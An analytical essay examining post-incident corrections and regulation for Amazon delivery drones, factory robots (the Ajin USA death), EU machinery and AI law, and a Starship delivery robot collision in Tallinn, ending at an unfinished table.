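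The second drone hit the crane at about 9:58, according to NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). The crane's operator had stopped work and was still assessing the first collision. The first drone had taken less than two minutes to reach the crane from Amazon's delivery centre. If the second was also on its way out, it left about seven minutes after the first stopped sending data. In that case, Amazon could have prevented the second collision by halting launches as soon as it lost contact with the first drone, even without knowing about the crane.

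Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on Thursday, the day after the collisions, and resumed them on Friday. By then it had finished an internal review and was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones", according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. It introduced "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for moving obstructions such as cranes. This changed human procedures, and Amazon announced no change to the drones.

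More frequent inspections would help crews notice obstacles sooner. If crews scan at 7:00 and noon, an obstacle that appears at a random time between scans goes unnoticed for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut the average to half an hour, but they would still miss a crane that went up just after a scan. Amazon did not disclose how often the new inspections would take place.

Amazon's conclusion about the drones is harder to accept. Even if they worked exactly as designed, a design that lets a drone fly into a large crane in daylight, with 10 miles of visibility, has a weakness. Amazon had put up a crane in its earlier tests, but evidently either those tests did not cover what happened in Tolleson or the drones passed them for reasons that did not apply there.

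The FAA and the NTSB had only just opened their investigations when Amazon announced that it would resume flights, as Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. Amazon did not wait for their findings, and the NTSB's factual reports give no probable cause. In March the drones had returned after a software correction went to the FAA, but in October they returned almost at once because Amazon considered the aircraft sound. A company that can resume flights sooner by judging its aircraft sound has a reason to blame procedures, even when changing the aircraft might protect people better.

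### Cables and an apartment building

On 18 November 2025, an MK30 drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a customer's garden. It damaged its propellers but made a controlled emergency landing. Amazon reported the incident itself and paid for the repair. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB classed the incident as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

Almost exactly a year later, the same thing happened with a worse result. On 20 November 2026, a drone that had just delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan, hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed. It lost a propeller, wobbled out of control and came down on a neighbour's garage. The customer, Jim Brennan, had seen the danger. "It's going to come up under that wire. And it did," he is quoted as saying in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*.

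Amazon had tested the loss of a motor many times by using software to stop one in flight, and the drone was supposed to return safely. But a cable can jerk the drone sideways as well as break a propeller, so the tests may not have reproduced the forces that made the drone hard to control in Michigan.

Two similar strikes do not necessarily mean that drones often hit cables. Amazon says its drones have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026. If that means 500,000, and Huntington Woods was the only cable strike this year, the rate is 1 in 500,000 deliveries, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 105,000. At 6,000 flights a day, even the lower rate would produce a strike about every 12 weeks. There may also have been strikes that nobody reported publicly.

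Another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026, weeks after deliveries began there. Ryan's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* describes a resident's video of the drone moving slowly towards the building before pieces fell. BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026) reports that Amazon told reporters the drone was in vertical flight. The resident said its propellers were still moving after it fell, so this does not look like a repeat of what happened at Pendleton.

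The FAA was still investigating the February crash in Richardson when it opened its Michigan inquiry in November, according to Arab48's *السلطات الأميركية تحقق في سقوط مسيّرة توصيل تابعة لـ"أمازون" فوق منزل* (2026). Amazon kept expanding during those nine months and planned to serve about 500 towns and cities by the end of 2026. Any fault the investigators find in the MK30 could therefore affect far more homes than it did in February.

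### What approval caught, and what may replace it

No public record shows the FAA rejecting any part of Amazon's 2025 correction. Amazon found the fault in its own test flights, and the FAA's role was to approve the plan for checking the repair. Needing that approval still gave Amazon a reason to produce evidence before it resumed deliveries. Waymo did not have to show anyone such evidence when it corrected how its cars behaved around school buses.

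The correction seems to have worked. There are no public reports of an MK30 switching off its motors in mid-air since the fleet returned to service, and the number of flights makes this fairly good evidence. It would help if Amazon published how many of those flights were in rain or dust, because thousands of flights in clear air hardly test the correction.

The FAA's reviews missed other weaknesses. The agency had cleared the MK30 for deliveries before Pendleton, although the drone apparently had no adequate check on a false landing signal. Its approval in March did not prevent the collisions with the crane or the cables. The FAA may have reviewed the altitude software carefully, but that review could not show whether Amazon's map was up to date or whether a drone could climb safely beneath a wire.

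In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, to make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. The rules would replace many individual exemptions with permits and certificates for operators, and manufacturers would declare that their drones met standards accepted by the FAA. The rules were still a proposal that November. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, cited the Tolleson collisions in its response, arguing that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes suggested "a systemic problem".

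A declaration could make approval faster and more consistent across manufacturers. The regulator would also rely more on the manufacturer's own judgement, so the standards would need to cover the failures that Amazon's tests missed. For a delivery drone, the standards could require that no single sensor can stop the motors in flight, and that the operator halts launches on a route after losing a drone there.

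## Factory robots and European machinery law

After a robot injures someone, a factory can change a great deal without altering the robot itself, because it usually owns the surrounding fence and gates and sets the rules for going through them. In the United States, it rarely needs permission to make changes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, can penalise an employer for breaking safety rules, but it does not normally approve a robot's return to service. Under European law, by contrast, anyone who alters a machine in certain risky ways takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

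### A death in a welding cell

Regina Elsea was a 20-year-old temporary worker at Ajin USA, a company in Cusseta, Alabama, that makes metal parts for Hyundai and Kia cars. On 18 June 2016, a sensor fault stopped a machine on the dashboard line. Two supervisors and several workers went into the robot cell, the gated enclosure that held the machine and the welding robots, and Elsea followed them. She was standing a foot and a half from her supervisor when a robot arm started and crushed her against another machine. She died the next morning. The fullest account is *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, a 2023 decision by a judge at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears employers' challenges to OSHA's citations.

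Sensor faults were routine on this line because welding dust settled on the sensors that detect whether a part is in place. Operators cleared these faults by wiping the sensors by hand. They could reach some sensors from the front of the cell, where a light curtain (a set of beams that stops the machine when something interrupts them) protected the workers. Elsea was trying to clear a sensor further in, beyond the light curtain's protection.

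Ajin had a written lockout procedure for entering the cell. Workers had to put the robots on hold, switch the control panel to manual and open the rear gate, which had an electrical interlock that deactivated the robots. Everyone who entered then had to hang a personal lock on the gate so that it could not close while anybody was inside. On the day of the accident, everyone who went in used the front gate, and nobody hung a lock. Michael Spikes, one of the supervisors in the cell, conceded at the trial that a single lock on the open gate would have kept the robot still.

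In the 15 minutes before the accident, a security camera recorded operators entering cells without locks five times while a supervisor was present. Ajin's managers had received emails about the problem in October 2014, November 2015 and May 2016, the last of them six weeks before Elsea's death.

Workers saved time by skipping the locks. One operator testified that replacing worn welding tips took three or four minutes with lockout and one or two without it. Another did the job four or five times a day, so she could save perhaps ten minutes a shift. OSHA's head, David Michaels, also blamed Ajin's customers, Hyundai and Kia. He argued in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) that they set such high production targets that their suppliers' employees often had to work six or seven days a week. No court tested that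 accusation, but if he was right, reminding workers about the locks would not have removed their reason for skipping them.

### What Ajin had to change

OSHA proposed about $2.5 million in penalties against Ajin in December 2016, and the company contested them. In the United States, the time allowed for correcting a contested violation generally does not start until the case is final, so a long dispute can delay the correction as well as the fine.

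Ajin did make one change soon after the accident, ordering between 200 and 400 locks. About 22 of some 30 workers had told an OSHA inspector that Ajin had not given them one. Ajin's records showed that some of them had locks, and the judge dismissed that charge. But one operator testified that she and a colleague had shared a lock during a shortage. Sharing defeats the purpose of a personal lock because the first person to leave may remove it while the other is still inside.

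The criminal case led to broader changes. Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully breaking the lockout rules, and in November 2020 a federal court fined it $500,000, the legal maximum, ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate, and put it on probation for three years under a safety plan. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, Ajin had to review its lockout procedures, inspect the plant weekly to check whether people followed them, and let employees report safety concerns anonymously. It also had to appoint a safety compliance officer and an outside auditor (OSHA, *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies*, 2020).

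The weekly inspections were probably the most useful part, because the written procedure would have saved Elsea if anyone had followed it. Anonymous reporting mattered too. After the accident, Ajin fired an operator for failing to lock out, and she was one of the workers who had told OSHA that they often entered without a lock. The company may have been right to start enforcing its rule, but her colleagues could easily have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

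Inspections can miss violations when staff know an inspector is present. An OSHA inspector toured Ajin's plant in March 2016, three months before the accident, and saw nobody break the lockout rules. Two operators later testified that staff knew he was in the building, and one recalled that everyone was told to be on their best behaviour. The security camera footage from June was more representative because people were working as they did on any other day. An auditor could check a random sample of recordings without warning the factory.

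Unprotected entries are also a much better measure than injuries. An operator who skips the locks four times a day, 250 days a year, makes 1,000 unprotected entries in that year and may well not be hurt in any of them.

The parts of the plan the two departments announced all concern human procedures. A hardware change could have removed workers' reason for going in, for example by moving the sensors to where a worker could wipe them from outside or by cleaning them with a jet of air. The integrator could also have fitted a scanner that prevents the robots from starting while it detects a person. Workers would still need lockout for larger repairs, but they would have fewer chances to skip it.

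### A correction that covered four machines out of forty

The March inspection had led to a different correction, which shows how narrowly a company may read an order. Ajin had 40 press welders, which join small fittings to car parts by squeezing them between two electrodes. The inspector cited four of them because nothing stopped the electrodes from closing on an operator's fingers. Ajin fitted thumb sensors to those four and left the other 36 unchanged. After Elsea's death, OSHA returned and cited five more.

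The inspector testified that he had told Ajin in March to guard all 40 machines, and the judge believed him. Ajin's own safety manager had also asked for money to guard the welders before that inspection, and the company had refused. Yet the judge decided that Ajin might honestly have misunderstood, because OSHA had cited only the machines used for small parts and had not told the company that the correction it reported was inadequate. The judge reduced the charge from wilful to serious, which cut the penalty from $124,709 to $12,471 a machine.

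The machines used for large parts had already injured workers in 2012, 2013 and 2014. Each time, an operator reached in to remove an extra nut and accidentally pressed the pedal. Ajin responded only to the citation. Anyone who had started from these injuries would have guarded every welder on which the same thing could happen, but OSHA said nothing that gave Ajin a reason to look further.

The full Commission took the case up for review after the judge's decision, according to OSHRC's *ALJ Decision in Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*, although OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) presents that decision as the end of the case. The case was still listed in OSHRC's *Commissioners' Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026), ten years after Elsea's death.

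### Who controls a robot cell

A factory robot often arrives as a bare arm with a controller. An integrator then builds the cell, adding the tools, conveyors, fences and sensors the job needs. This splits the power to make changes after an incident among at least four parties.

| Party | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | The arm, its controller and its software | It does not run the factory and may never see the finished cell |
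| Integrator | The layout, the guards and how they connect to the controls | Its contract may end once the cell is working |
| Employer | Procedures, staffing and maintenance; it can also pay for changes to the cell | It may not know why the integrator designed the cell as it did |
| Inspector | What the employer must correct, through citations and penalties | Visits are rare, and the employer can contest a citation for years |

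After Elsea's death, OSHA cited the employer and the two staffing agencies that supplied it with about 250 temporary workers. OSHA faulted the agencies for not using lockout procedures or making sure workers had locks. A staffing agency can train its workers, or refuse to send them to a dangerous plant, but it can hardly redesign a robot cell.

OSHA understandably did not cite the robot's maker or the cell's designer, since the interlock would have worked if people had used it. But whoever placed a sensor that gathered dust deep inside the cell made it likely that operators would go in several times a day. An employer who wants to change this design may have to pay the integrator to come back and do the work.

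### Old robots and new standards

Factory robots can stay in use for decades, so many of them are older than the current safety standards. When the American standard for industrial robots, R15.06, was revised in 1999, a dispute arose over whether robots already in use should be exempt.

There is a reasonable case for exempting old robots. An old controller may not accept modern safety sensors, and replacing it could cost more than the robot is worth. Rebuilding a cell that has run safely for years can also introduce new faults. But workers beside old robots are just as easy to injure, and a permanent exemption makes it cheaper to keep the more dangerous machine. I expect a rule based on hazard to work better than one based on age. Employers would have to assess every old cell by a fixed date and correct the serious hazards, but the cells would not have to match new ones in every detail.

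ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the current international standard for industrial robots, and R15.06-2025 is its American version. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell and the task. Both are mainly for people who design and build new equipment, and publishing them does not by itself oblige a factory to rebuild an existing cell. But Part 2 relies on a risk assessment of the whole installation, and the old assessment no longer describes the cell once the factory fits a faster arm or a sharper tool. An integrator who makes such a change would be wise to follow the 2025 version for everything the change affects.

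American employers must follow OSHA's binding rules however old their machines are. The rules on lockout and press welders, for example, applied to Ajin regardless of the age of its equipment. Employers also have a general legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and a published standard can help OSHA prove that a hazard is recognised.

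European law has separate rules for designing machines and for using them. A machine that met the design rules when it was sold does not have to meet later ones, but the employer must still keep it safe for workers under a separate directive on work equipment. The design rules apply again when somebody substantially modifies the machine.

### The European test for a substantial modification

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that did not define "substantial modification". It covers most factory robots but excludes cars, as well as aircraft where aviation law already covers the same safety requirements.

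A change is a substantial modification only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Somebody makes the change, by physical or digital means, after the machine has been sold or first used.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. That hazard or risk requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

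Under the third condition, a new guard connected to the controls counts only if it is needed because the change made the machine more dangerous. Suppose a factory doubles the speed of an arm and then needs a light curtain connected to the safety controls to protect people from it. That is a substantial modification, provided the manufacturer had not planned for the higher speed. Adding the same light curtain to an arm that works exactly as before normally isn't a substantial modification.

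A person or company that makes a substantial modification is treated as the manufacturer of the modified machine. If the change affects the safety of only one machine in an assembly of several, the duties cover only that machine, provided the risk assessment shows this. The modifier must carry out the assessment, prepare the technical documents and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine meets the safety requirements. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt. The rule is stricter for importers and dealers, who take on the manufacturer's duties if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected".

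For most machinery, the manufacturer, or anyone who takes the manufacturer's place, carries out a new safety assessment itself, without approval from a public authority. Only the categories with the strictest procedures always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products. Authorities can check compliance later, and can ask for a machine's source code if they need it for the check. In most cases, a European factory that substantially modifies a robot therefore authorises its own change, but it has to document its reasons and take legal responsibility for them.

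Accidents can change which machines need a notified body. The European Commission can add a category to the strictest list if the machines present a serious risk and, for example, similar serious or fatal accidents keep happening. It must also consider near misses. Member states report this information every five years, which is slow for a technology that changes as quickly as robotics. However, a government worried about a category can raise it with the Commission at any time.

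### Machines that change their own behaviour

The Machinery Regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", including robots that keep learning after they are sold. Before the sale, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine develops in the way intended. This requirement suits a robot that gradually learns a better grip, but it is harder to apply to one that may learn something its maker did not expect.

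The regulation also prohibits a self-evolving control system from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times. For example, a robot could learn a faster route between two conveyors, but not one that enters the walkway beside them.

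Manufacturers must make it possible to record how software-based safety systems reach their decisions, and to keep that data for a year. A log of the safety software versions installed must be kept for five years. After an accident, these records could show which version was running and why it failed to stop the arm. However, their purpose is to demonstrate compliance to the authorities. The criminal case against Ajin took more than four years to reach a sentence, so somebody would need to secure the decision data soon after an accident.

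Machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform a safety function are on the strictest list, so a notified body has to be involved. But the regulation's definitions do not cover "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning on the factory floor clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a model that its maker trains in a laboratory, freezes and replaces twice a year. The answer could determine whether anyone outside the company examines such a model. A frozen model is easier to test because it stays the same between updates, but each replacement can change its behaviour more abruptly than gradual learning would.

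### Changes that the maker planned in advance

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is never a substantial modification. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar but stricter exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they have been sold. The provider must have determined the changes at the time of the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documents. The predetermined change control plans that American regulators approve for medical devices are based on a similar idea.

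The Machinery Regulation's definition does not specify how detailed a plan must be. A sentence in the manual such as "the software may receive updates" should not be enough, because nobody can assess the risk of an update from it. A useful plan would identify the part that may change, the tests that each new version must pass and the limits it must stay within.

The European Union amended both laws in July 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover.

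This timetable mostly no longer applies to machinery. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the AI Act's full set of high-risk rules no longer applies directly to machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including those on risk management, technical documents, human oversight, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

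The commentary's list of articles does not include Article 43, which contains the AI Act's exception for planned changes. A robot that learns may therefore depend on the Machinery Regulation's looser wording. The Commission could still close much of the gap, because the list does include the AI Act's rules on technical documents, which require a description of any predetermined changes. Until the new requirements exist, manufacturers may rely on standards adopted under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

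The amendments also narrowed what the AI Act treats as a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify, which sensibly excludes software that helps a robot pack boxes faster. But this test gives the provider's stated purpose a lot of weight. Workers may come to rely on a camera that stops the arm when a hand appears, even if the provider sold it only for finding boxes.

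### Who is liable when an update injures someone

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Most robots now in factories therefore remain under the 1985 rules. It is less certain how courts will treat an old robot that receives new software after that date.

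Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. Under the new directive, that defence fails if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or if the manufacturer did not supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer that learns of a dangerous fault therefore has a reason to correct it and to test the correction properly. It is not liable merely because it later produced a better version.

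A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer and can be liable for defects. For machinery, the directive takes its definition of a substantial modification from the safety rules, so the four conditions in the Machinery Regulation affect who pays compensation as well as who does the paperwork. The company can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect. If a factory strengthens a robot's arm, making it heavier, and the original brake then fails, the factory would have to show that the added weight had not overloaded the brake.

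An injured worker may find it hard to prove what software did. Once the worker has made a plausible case, the directive allows a court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results and the records of the robot's decisions.

### One injury and three possible changes

Suppose a robot in a European factory injures a worker in 2027. She had bent down to free a jammed box, and the vision system that should have stopped the arm did not recognise her as a person. The factory considers three changes.

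The first is a fixed fence. It keeps people away from the arm and creates no new hazard, so it is not a substantial modification. But if the fence stands too close, the arm could crush somebody against it. If the only solution were an interlocked gate connected to the safety controls, the change could meet all four conditions for a substantial modification. Moving the fence back half a metre would be cheaper and safer.

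The second is a light curtain wired into the safety controller, the part of the control system that stops the arm in an emergency. This modifies the safety control system, but the danger from the arm existed before the accident, and the light curtain reduces it. It is therefore not a substantial modification as long as nothing else becomes more dangerous. In particular, the factory needs to check that the arm cannot restart by itself when a worker has passed through the beams and is standing inside, and that the new wiring does not disable an existing emergency stop. If the factory also removes the old fence to save space, it has to assess the two changes together, and they may then count as a substantial modification.

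The third is a new version of the vision model, which the robot's maker has retrained with pictures of people bending down. If the maker had planned for such updates, this is not a substantial modification, even if the new version turns out to be worse at recognising people in dark clothing. It does not meet the second condition, so its effect on risk is not considered. The maker still has a general duty to keep its products compliant and may be liable for a defective update, but the test for a substantial modification would not require anyone to assess the machine again.

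If the maker had not planned the update, the factory and the maker would have to compare the two versions. Suppose the new version misses people in dark clothing more often, so the cell now needs a light curtain connected to the safety controls. The update would then be a substantial modification, and the maker would probably be responsible for it. If the factory had retrained the model with its own pictures, the factory would probably be responsible. The two companies should settle in their contract who carries out an update when the maker supplies it and the factory presses the button to install it.

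The vision model is also the hardest of the three changes to test. An engineer can measure the fence, and can trip the light curtain a few hundred times in an afternoon. If the new model recognises a person in all of 3,000 varied test scenes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate. With 100 approaches to the arm each day, that could mean a missed person every ten days. The factory would do better to install the fence or the light curtain first and use the new model as an additional safeguard.

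### Whether the law discourages safer machines

A factory manager who reads that modifying a robot can legally make the company its manufacturer may decide not to modify it. A manufacturer has to do engineering work, prepare documents and take on legal risk, and a small firm may have nobody who can do the assessment. It could feel safer to put up a warning sign and remind staff to be careful, which is roughly what Ajin had been doing before Elsea died.

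This fear is misplaced for most safety improvements. A change that only makes a machine safer does not meet the third condition, even if it involves a lot of wiring. Leaving a known hazard in place does not protect the employer either, because employers must provide safe equipment in any case. If a change creates a new danger, it is reasonable to expect whoever made the change to examine that danger.

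The objection is stronger when a change makes a machine much safer overall but adds a smaller hazard. If a factory installs a powered table that brings parts out to the workers, they no longer have to enter the cell, which removes the greatest danger. But the table can crush a foot, and it needs a light curtain connected to the safety controls. Installing it is therefore a substantial modification, unless the manufacturer had planned for such a table. Under the test, the factory cannot offset the new hazard against the larger reduction in risk.

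The fourth condition limits this problem. If the factory put a powered brush inside the cell to clean the sensors, the brush would also be a new hazard, but the existing fence and interlock might already protect people from it. The factory would then need no new guard and would not become the manufacturer.

The factory would have to do the assessment for the table, and I think it should. People often pay less attention to the side effects of a safety improvement than to those of a faster arm, and a crushed foot is a serious injury. Since the factory can usually do the assessment itself, the delay should be days or weeks rather than the months a regulator might need. The greater risk is that managers will avoid harmless changes because they are unsure how the test applies. The Commission could reduce that risk by publishing worked examples of common changes, including fences, light curtains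 and software updates.

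## Delivery robots and humanoids in public places

A factory can fence off a robot and train everyone who works near it. On a pavement or at a public show, the people at risk may be children, or bus passengers who don't know a robot is there. If a robot hurts somebody, the company that runs it holds most of the evidence and may describe the repair before anyone else has seen the recordings. Starship Technologies, an Estonian company whose small wheeled robots deliver food and parcels, described a repair this early in October 2026.

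### A red light in Tallinn

In ERR's *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, Tallinn's bus company, TLT, says a Starship robot making deliveries for Bolt drove onto a pedestrian crossing in the city centre against a red light at about 6 p.m. on Monday 26 October. A bus driver braked hard, and up to nine standing passengers fell and hurt themselves. La Nación's *Un colectivo chocó con un robot repartidor y varios pasajeros resultaron heridos* describes a video in which the robot braked twice on the crossing. The bus hit it the second time.

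The figure of nine comes from TLT, and most of the injuries were probably minor. TLT board member Andrei Novikov said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that the driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, nobody said they did, and the bus continued on its route. One passenger later complained to TLT about their health.

The braking injured the passengers, and the robot never touched them. Even a small, slow robot can create a risk when a bus driver has to avoid it. The law firm NJORD had overlooked this when it described delivery robots as too small and slow to pose an extra risk to traffic, though that may be true of a robot bumping into somebody. Novikov said that in the dark the driver may not have known whether the object was a robot, an animal or a cyclist.

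### A diagnosis within days

Soon afterwards, Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, said the robot had misread the signals because it was dark, a lit advertisement stood behind the traffic light, and the pedestrian and car signals were in the same line of sight. La Nación also reports him as saying that the robot's sensitivity to light had not worked properly. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* describes this fault as a light sensor that did not work properly. A broken sensor might need replacing on one robot, whereas badly tuned recognition software could affect every robot that uses it.

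Starship's internal investigation was still going on when Aaviksoo told ERR News that the improvements would be "primarily software-based" because the robot is largely a software-based machine. That makes software the easiest thing to change, but it doesn't show that software alone caused the collision.

A robot should be able to detect a bus even when it misreads a traffic light. Aaviksoo said the robot may have decided to cross partly because no vehicles were approaching it, according to El Cronista. But a bus was coming, so the robot either failed to detect it in time or gave it too little weight.

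A 2017 accident suggests how the second could happen. A car and a Starship robot collided on a Tallinn crossing where the robot had a green light. In Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus*, Starship's Allan Martinson said that the robot had detected the car but kept going because it had priority. The software has presumably changed a lot since then. But if it still relies on priority, a robot that mistakes red for green will also keep going when it detects the bus, so a single error will defeat both safeguards. Better recognition of traffic lights would make that error rarer, but the robot would still rely on priority.

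### Four thousand earlier crossings

Aaviksoo said in Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) that Starship's robots had already passed this junction more than 4,000 times. If all those crossings were comparable tests and none failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate before the collision of about 1 in 1,300. But crossing in daylight hardly tests whether a robot can pick out a red light in front of a lit advertisement. If only a tenth of the crossings were in the dark, 400 were relevant, and the bound rises to about 1 in 130.

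The date may also matter. Estonia's clocks had gone back the day before, so by 6 p.m. that Monday the sun had been down for more than an hour. At 6 p.m. the previous Friday, it had only just set. Robots making early-evening deliveries therefore went from working at dusk to working in full darkness over one weekend.

Some of the 4,000 may not have been successes either. A robot that crosses on red when no vehicle is coming causes no collision and perhaps no complaint. If Starship has kept the camera images, it could check this by running the old and new software on them and counting how often each version reads the light correctly. Recorded images work for this test because the robot reads the signal before it sets off, so the images don't depend on what the new version would do next.

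Starship routed its robots around the junction during its investigation, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in an online register of robot incidents. *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026) reports the same restriction and the company's plan to update the software. Avoiding one junction was quick and easy, but other junctions presumably have bright signs behind their signals too. A restriction based on Starship's explanation would have covered all of those after dark. Tallinn could also ask for the advertisement to be dimmed or moved, as Tempe replaced its misleading brick paving after the Uber crash.

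### The remote team's ten minutes

Novikov said the robot had "fled". Aaviksoo disputed this, telling ERR News that the robot had contacted Starship's back-office team, whose task was to move it off the road, and had then waited by the kerb for about ten minutes. El Cronista reports that the ten minutes came before the call for help, which would mean the robot waited without anyone guiding it. Starship holds the data that could settle the order of events.

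Moving the robot was reasonable because it was an obstacle in rush-hour traffic and nobody was trapped under it. Cruise's car should have stayed where it was because a woman was underneath it.

The team's assessment of the passengers was weaker. Aaviksoo said the situation had seemed clear because the bus had left and his staff saw no police or rescue vehicles. But the bus had left partly to avoid holding up traffic, and a low robot's cameras can hardly show whether people have fallen inside a bus. Starship could require its remote staff to phone the bus company after any such collision. This change to human procedures would work even if engineers never established why the robot had crossed.

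Starship's staff do not watch every robot all the time. Aaviksoo said that would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable with several thousand robots around the world. A robot could instead ask a person for help whenever it was unsure about a signal. But the person might give a wrong answer, as Waymo's agent did about a school bus, and a robot that misread a signal with high confidence would not ask.

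### What Estonian law requires

Estonia added delivery robots to its Traffic Act in 2017. Maria Pashkevich of the country's Transport Administration explained the main duties to ERR News:

- When crossing a road, the robot must make sure that it is safe to do so, give way where required and not endanger others.
- After an accident, the operator or user must ensure that the robot stops and poses no further danger.
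- If someone has been injured or killed and the operator can recognise this, for example through a camera, the operator or user must notify the Emergency Response Centre and follow its instructions.

The last duty is awkward in a case like Tallinn's, because an operator that sees less of what its robots do has less to report. Pashkevich said her agency's accident system did not yet list any casualties from delivery robot accidents, but acknowledged that some accidents may not have reached the police.

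It is less clear who counts as the driver. NJORD says the robot's possessor is liable just as a car driver would be, and the user must have liability insurance. According to Xataka's *Un robot de reparto provoca un accidente con nueve heridos en Tallin*, Bolt would be responsible if it owns the robot. But Bolt may have had little influence over how the robot recognised traffic lights.

The Act's definition of controlling a robot, reproduced on the language portal Sõnaveeb, includes setting its path and giving it instructions for moving and stopping. This applies "only to the extent that the self-driving delivery robot follows such instructions". A company could argue that it had instructed the robot to stop at red lights and that the robot had not followed the instruction, but this argument would be weak if the company also wrote the software that failed to recognise the light.

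Responsibility is simpler to assign when a person drives remotely. In July 2026 a remotely driven Bliq taxi collided with a car in Tallinn. Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver, who is fully responsible for the vehicle (IntelliNews, *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*).

The injured bus passengers can claim from the bus's motor insurer no matter who caused the accident, Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR News. If the robot or its operator was to blame, the insurer may recover the money from the robot's owner. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to examine Starship's account of the accident, but it can't order a change to the software.

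None of the duties that Pashkevich and NJORD describe requires an outsider to approve new software before it goes onto the robots. Starship could probably authorise its own correction and end its own restriction. It promised to share the result of its investigation with the public and the police, but a month after the collision it had apparently published neither a result nor details of a finished correction. The Machine Record listed no regulator or court document on the case at that point.

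### The Arizona lawsuit

A 73-year-old Arizona woman is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up (Wilkins, 2026, *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*). *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) had covered the suit in July. The AI Incident Database lists a 2024 report that a Starship robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction and knocked over an employee, who was injured. It is unclear whether the lawsuit concerns the same event.

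If the woman's allegation is true, the robot failed to avoid her and then kept moving after it hit her. Engineers could address the second fault without solving the first by making the robot stay still after any contact with a person until somebody has checked. The same rule would have suited Cruise's cars.

If Starship made that change, the woman's lawyers would want to tell the jury that the company could have made it earlier. American evidence law would probably stop them from using the change to prove that Starship was at fault.

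### Why a later repair usually cannot prove fault

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers measures that would have made an earlier injury less likely. A party cannot use such a measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Most states have a similar rule, and Arizona's is close to the federal one.

The committee that drafted the federal rule gave two reasons for it. First, a repair isn't an admission of fault, because a careful company may improve its product after an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Second, and more important to the committee, people might hesitate to make things safer if their repairs could be used against them in court.

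The rule has exceptions. A court may admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness. If the other side disputes who controlled the product or whether a precaution was feasible, the court may also admit the evidence to prove that point. A company that wants to keep the repair from the jury will therefore often concede that the repair was possible.

The table shows how the rule would apply to a collision like the one in Tallinn if it had happened in the United States and an injured passenger had sued the robot's operator in federal court.

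| Evidence | Does Rule 407 exclude it? |
|---|---|
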